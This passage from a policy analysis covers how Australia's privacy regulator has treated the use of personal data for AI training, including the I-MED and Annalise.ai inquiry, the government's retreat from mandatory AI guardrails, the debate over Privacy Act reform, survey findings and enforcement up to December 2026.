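Research ethics committees had approved published studies of Annalise.ai's software, in some cases with a waiver of consent. A committee can grant a waiver if, among other conditions, the risks are low and asking people for consent is impracticable. The case for waivers is that if researchers ask 200,000 people for permission to use old records, most won't reply, and the remaining sample will be small and biased.

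I-MED took a different route. It argued that it needed neither notice nor consent because the data was no longer personal information. The OAIC established that between April 2020 and January 2022 I-MED had shared fewer than 30 million patient studies, along with a similar number of diagnostic reports. A study is one complete imaging session and may contain several images. I-MED had not told the patients or asked for their consent. Before sharing the data, it had:

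- separated it from the underlying dataset
- scanned the records with text recognition software
- used two hashing techniques, which turn identifiers such as patient numbers, names and addresses into codes
- moved dates to random ones within a set number of years
- grouped certain fields into large cohorts so that unusual patients did not stand out
- blacked out text inside the scans or near their edges.

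I-MED's contract barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. Annalise.ai also had to store the data securely and tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake. The OAIC said such mistakes happened in a "very small number" of cases but gave no figure. Annalise.ai found and reported them, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material.

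The companies gave the OAIC samples of the data, and its staff found no identifiable personal information in them. Kind closed the inquiries on 31 July 2025, satisfied that I-MED had made the risk of re-identification low enough, though not zero. She regarded the errors as relatively minor and presented the case as an example of good privacy practice.

### What the inquiry left open

Mallesons called the outcome a "rare public blueprint" for health AI. JWS's *Digital Bytes* (2025) overstated it, saying that the OAIC had determined that I-MED did not breach the Act. The OAIC had only made preliminary inquiries, which are used to decide whether to investigate. Its closure statement said that it had not opened an investigation or compelled any documents, and that it was not endorsing I-MED's practices. Kind can still investigate the company. The case is good evidence of what the OAIC will accept,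 but it has much less legal weight than a determination.

The finding also depends on where the data was. In *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, an article by the consumer group CHOICE, an OAIC spokesperson said that data de-identified under strict controls, as in this case, might not be de-identified if someone released it publicly. In an earlier case, the Department of Health published a dataset containing encrypted Medicare provider numbers that could be decrypted, potentially allowing someone to re-identify the providers. In OAIC's *MBS/PBS data publication*, the Commissioner considered that the department had breached three principles, including APP 6.

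The risk may also grow over time. Otorepec warned at the guidance's launch that de-identified information is increasingly possible to re-identify, especially once it leaves an organisation's control. None of the contract terms the OAIC listed required Annalise.ai to delete the data when training ended. The draft Bill's note on singling people out may also make a similar project harder, because hashed patient numbers that still link a patient's scans together could single out that patient.

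Under the OAIC's guidance, de-identifying personal information is itself a secondary use. I-MED therefore needed consent or an exception to de-identify the health records, even if it needed neither to share the resulting data. The OAIC does not address this in its published report.

I-MED could probably have justified de-identifying the data under APP 6. In its general guidelines on APP 6, the OAIC lists de-identification among the normal internal business practices that people may reasonably expect, and says that de-identifying sensitive information is directly related to the purpose of collecting it. The Act also requires organisations to take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify information that they no longer need for a permitted purpose, as the OAIC's *De-identification and the Privacy Act* explains.

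But a patient might well expect an organisation to strip names from old records before archiving them, and still be surprised if it prepared millions of scans for a commercial AI venture. If the OAIC considers only the act of de-identifying, almost any organisation can turn its records into training data without asking anyone, provided it de-identifies them well. If the OAIC also considers the reason for de-identifying, I-MED would have had to meet the test that Carter and Prictor thought it would struggle to pass. The guidelines support the first approach but do not discuss de-identification for AI training.

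Enrico Coiera, who directs the Centre for Health Informatics at Macquarie University, told the consumer group CHOICE that companies should ask patients for consent to use their data to build AI, especially if there is a risk of identification. An OAIC spokesperson told CHOICE that the APPs require consent only in limited circumstances, and not always for AI training.

I-MED welcomed the outcome in its *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* (2025) and said it had followed best-practice frameworks. It has nonetheless begun asking permission to use scans for AI training, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*. Corrs Chambers Westgarth advised businesses, if only to protect their reputations, to tell customers how they may use de-identified data. The firm also warned that making AI training a condition of service could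 be an unfair contract term under consumer law.

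## Reception, enforcement and the debate on AI law

### First reactions

In early coverage, iTnews' *OAIC draws lines on data usage for generative AI training* said the guidance showed how the regulator "intends to adjudicate mass ingestion of data into AI models" under the Act. Capital Brief's *Privacy regulator issues new AI guidance* quoted Kind's warning to businesses against using AI products just because they are available.

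The Future of Privacy Forum saw a shift "from enforcement-focused oversight to proactive guidance", though it thought closer scrutiny might follow. It called the requirements rigorous and stressed that the OAIC had not banned scraping but had set detailed conditions that organisations may find hard to meet.

Mallesons linked the guidance to slow law reform. Without substantive changes to the Act, the firm said, the OAIC was using guidance to explain how current law might apply to controversial practices, including online tracking, facial recognition and AI training. JWS thought the I-MED outcome gave "some comfort" that there are lawful ways to train AI. The outcome is mostly reassuring for organisations that can de-identify their data as thoroughly as I-MED did, and is little help to a developer whose model needs recognisable faces.

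Some critics thought the Act and the government gave Australians too little protection. Shortly before the guidance came out, Meta gave evidence about training AI on Australian users' posts. Engadget's *Meta scraped every Australian user's account to train its AI* reported that Meta let users in the European Union block this use of their data. Senator David Shoebridge said that Australians' data would also have been protected if Australia had the same laws.

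The guidance only partly addresses Shoebridge's point, because the OAIC can recommend an opt-out but cannot create a right to one. The comparison with Europe is also less one-sided than it sounds, because European law has a legitimate interests basis that the Privacy Act lacks, and a Meta executive said it was still unclear how European privacy law applies to AI training.

### From mandatory guardrails back to existing law

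When the OAIC published the guidance, the government was considering binding rules for AI. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a set of ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or deploy AI. It was also consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. In an October 2024 submission, the OAIC supported the mandatory guardrails and asked the government to introduce them by strengthening existing regulatory frameworks.

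The government did not go ahead with mandatory guardrails. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that helps industry adopt AI, condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six recommended practices. The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. White & Case's *Year in Review* (2025) listed the mandatory guardrails as "abandoned" and described the focus as improving existing technology-neutral laws.

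The Australian Government (2026) confirmed this direction on 1 April 2026, when it tabled its response to a Senate inquiry into AI. It said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and listed privacy first among them. The OAIC therefore got only part of what it had asked for, because existing regulators remain responsible for dealing with AI risks but have no binding AI guardrails to enforce.

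The Australian Government gave a new AI Safety Institute $29.8 million over four years to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but said the institute would not be a regulator itself. The Privacy Act therefore remains the main federal protection for people whose information ends up in training data, and the OAIC's non-binding guidance matters more than it would have alongside an AI statute.

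Two other policies in the response affect training data. The government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers copy protected works for training without permission. A developer that satisfies the OAIC may still need a copyright licence for the web pages it trains on. The government is also looking for ways to open up valuable datasets for pilot AI projects, including training local models. Its data strategy refers to "non-sensitive" datasets, but these can still contain information about identifiable people. Federal agencies are APP entities, so they would face the same questions about secondary use as a bank that wants to train a model on old customer queries.

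### The "best interests" proposal

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, made the most radical official proposal. Its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, recommended giving organisations an alternative way to comply with the Privacy Act, by meeting a "best interests" test. The report also advised against a right to erasure, which would let people have their information deleted.

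Kind criticised the proposal in an opinion piece that month and again in a May 2026 speech published on the OAIC's website. Kind called the proposal a radical shift away from a rights-based regime. For example, a doctor might not have to ask patients before using an AI scribe (software that takes notes during a consultation), or even tell them about it, if the doctor could show that this was in their best interests. Kind doubted that an organisation could show it was acting in people's best interests while denying them basic controls, and thought few would take the legal risk. At worst, Kind argued, the proposal could lead companies to spend less on privacy and cause a sharp rise in data breaches.

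These objections are in tension, because the alternative could not do much damage if few organisations dared to use it. Kind also described the proposal as scrapping all the APPs, which goes further than the OAIC's own briefing notes, where it is an "alternative compliance pathway". The stronger objection is that a best interests test would leave the first judgement to the organisation that wants the data, whereas consent leaves the choice to the individual.

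How much the proposal would have helped AI developers depends on which interests count. In the speech, Kind referred both to the best interests of individuals' privacy and, in the doctor example, to the patient's best interests more generally. Training a commercial model rarely improves anybody's privacy, so a developer would struggle to pass a test limited to privacy interests. A test that counted a person's interests more generally would be easier to pass, at least for a company like I-MED, which could argue that better diagnostic software benefits patients.

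According to Kind, the Productivity Commission retreated in its final report in December 2025. It dropped the best interests defence and supported a "fair and reasonable" test, which had long been central to proposals to reform the Act, though it disagreed with the government about how to write the test into law. The OAIC had argued for such a test in its own submission that September. But the test also focuses more on outcomes than on procedures, so the Commission may have given up less than Kind's account suggests.

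### The second round of Privacy Act reform

Parliament passed a first round of amendments in late 2024, which gave the OAIC new enforcement powers but left the main rules on collecting and reusing personal information in place. In July 2025, Mallesons reported, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the government was still working on the second round, possibly with a focus on AI. Around the start of 2026, the Association of Corporate Counsel, a body for in-house lawyers, described the second round as "yet to unfold". It expected this round to have a bigger impact than the first, with changes such as the removal of the small business exemption.

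The draft Bill of 31 August 2026 includes the fair and reasonable test but keeps the small business exemption. Until Parliament passes a version of it, developers still have to comply with APPs 3 and 6 as the guidance describes them. If the Bill passes, the OAIC will have to rewrite much of the guidance, because the new test would replace both principles.

The rules for children may change sooner. The first round of amendments required a Children's Online Privacy Code, due by December 2026. Under the draft Kind described in the May speech, online services could collect only what is strictly necessary to provide the service. They would also have to delete a child's information within 30 days of a request, and de-identifying it would not be enough. A company that had already trained a model on that information might be unable to comply fully because of the limits of unlearning.

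The OAIC has extended its position on training in other documents. According to Bright Law's *Privacy update June 2026* (2026), it revised its general guidelines on APP 3 to include examples on AI and data scraping and to clarify that organisations must minimise the data they collect. It also sponsored a resolution on AI training that the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of privacy regulators, adopted in September 2025. The resolution's principles include data security and individuals' rights, which the 2024 guidance largely did not cover.

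### What the surveys show

Kind has cited two surveys to explain why the OAIC is focusing on AI training. In the first, which the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) commissioned in 2025, 83% of consumers agreed that a company should seek consent before it trains AI models on their data. Kind reported that in the second, the OAIC's own 2026 Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey, 93% of respondents said that training AI models and products such as chatbots on personal information was "not fair and reasonable".

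Kind took the second figure as evidence that concern had intensified since the first. The figures do not show this, because the surveys asked different questions. People who want companies to ask first may still consent, and those who call training unfair may mean training without consent. Other results from the OAIC survey do show widespread unease. Mitchell's *Australians demand fairer data use as AI trust sinks* (2026) reported that 87% of Australians were more concerned about privacy than five years earlier. RIMPA's *Australians Want Greater Transparency and Control Over Their Data* (2026) reported that 69% saw AI as a privacy risk.

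The figures are weaker evidence about the reasonable expectations exception in APP 6, because the exception depends on what people would expect, not on what they would approve of. The ACCC question was about what companies should do, and the OAIC question was about fairness. A Facebook user may expect Meta to train on their posts and still think it is wrong. The questions were also general, whereas the legal test depends on the circumstances. A company that puts a clear notice above a chatbot's input box could still rely on the exception, even if most Australians dislike AI training.

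The 93% figure would be more relevant under the draft Bill, because the survey question used almost the same words as the proposed test. A court would still have to apply the statutory factors to the particular case. For now, the surveys are better evidence for the OAIC's choice of priorities and for changing the law than for any claim that a company has broken it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

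In the May 2026 speech, Kind said that the OAIC had spent two years examining specific cases of AI training by AI companies and by organisations that wanted to reuse data they already held. The I-MED inquiry had ended without a finding of non-compliance. Other investigations were continuing and "likely to result in determinations or other regulatory action later this year". Kind expected those decisions to explain how the OAIC interprets "purpose", "use" and "disclosure", the terms on which most disputes about reusing data for training will depend.

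OAIC does not seem to have issued a decision on AI training by mid-November. The latest entries in its public list, *Privacy determinations*, dated from June 2026, and none of the ten most recent concerned AI training. Those ten omit a recent decision against American Express that Bright Law covered in its June update, so the list is not a perfect guide. But the releases in OAIC's *Media centre* from late July to early November do not mention any action on AI training either, though they do include a new investigation into the maker of an app for smart glasses.

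The OAIC has said little about Meta. In late 2025 some Australian Facebook users received notifications that Meta was about to start training AI on user data. Meta told the OAIC that the notifications were caused by a technical issue and related to its activities in other countries. In its briefing notes, the OAIC repeats this explanation and instructs officials who are asked about investigations to say that it does not comment on ongoing ones.

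Recent rulings on other technologies are also relevant to AI training. Bunnings, a hardware chain, challenged Kind's determination against its use of facial recognition in stores. According to Kind, the Administrative Review Tribunal found that general signs about video surveillance did not give customers enough notice of such a new technology. The tribunal also found that APP 1 requires a formal, documented risk assessment from the outset for new and potentially invasive practices. Both findings support the guidance, which tells developers to mention AI training explicitly in their notices and assess privacy risks before they build a dataset.

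The OAIC has also made determinations on tracking pixels, small pieces of code that send data about a website's visitors to companies such as Meta. Hamilton Locke's *Tracking pixels and targeted advertising* said the determinations help to clarify what counts as personal information and when an organisation "holds" it. Both points affect when APP 6 applies to training.

Limited resources may partly explain the slow progress on AI training. Kind said in May that privacy complaints had risen 30% in a year. The OAIC also expected to take on about 120,000 newly regulated entities from July 2026, under changes to money-laundering law, without extra funding. Complaints are unlikely to expose many training cases, since people rarely know that a developer has used their information. In the OAIC's survey, about half of people with a concern about how an organisation handled their data didn't raise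 it. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the OAIC opening investigations itself.

The OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices on 3 December 2026. These followed a review, begun in January, of how 60 organisations' privacy policies explained in-person collection of information. Crotty (2026), in *Agencies on notice as privacy watchdog cracks down on personal data handling*, reported that some policies used vague or legalistic language. One real estate agent's policy mentioned collecting information through conversations with its representatives, but not that it collected information at open houses or why it did so.

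The notices did not concern AI training, but the OAIC could use the same power against developers. IAPP's *OAIC's privacy sweep highlights new enforcement powers, in-person data collection concerns* explained that infringement notices cover certain technical breaches, including deficiencies in privacy notices. The OAIC would probably find it much easier to penalise a company for a policy that fails to explain AI training than to prove that the training itself breached APP 6. Such a penalty would not settle whether the training was lawful, because the company could correct its policy and still have no right to train on the data it had already collected.

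Courts can also impose penalties, but when the Federal Court ordered the first under the Act in 2025, it penalised Australian Clinical Labs for poor data security.

A new disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026 covers automated decisions but not training. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explained that privacy policies will have to describe how organisations use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The duty can apply even when the software is ordinary or a person makes the final decision. An insurer that uses a model to help decide claims may therefore have to disclose that use, but the new duty does not require it to disclose that it trained the model on old claims.
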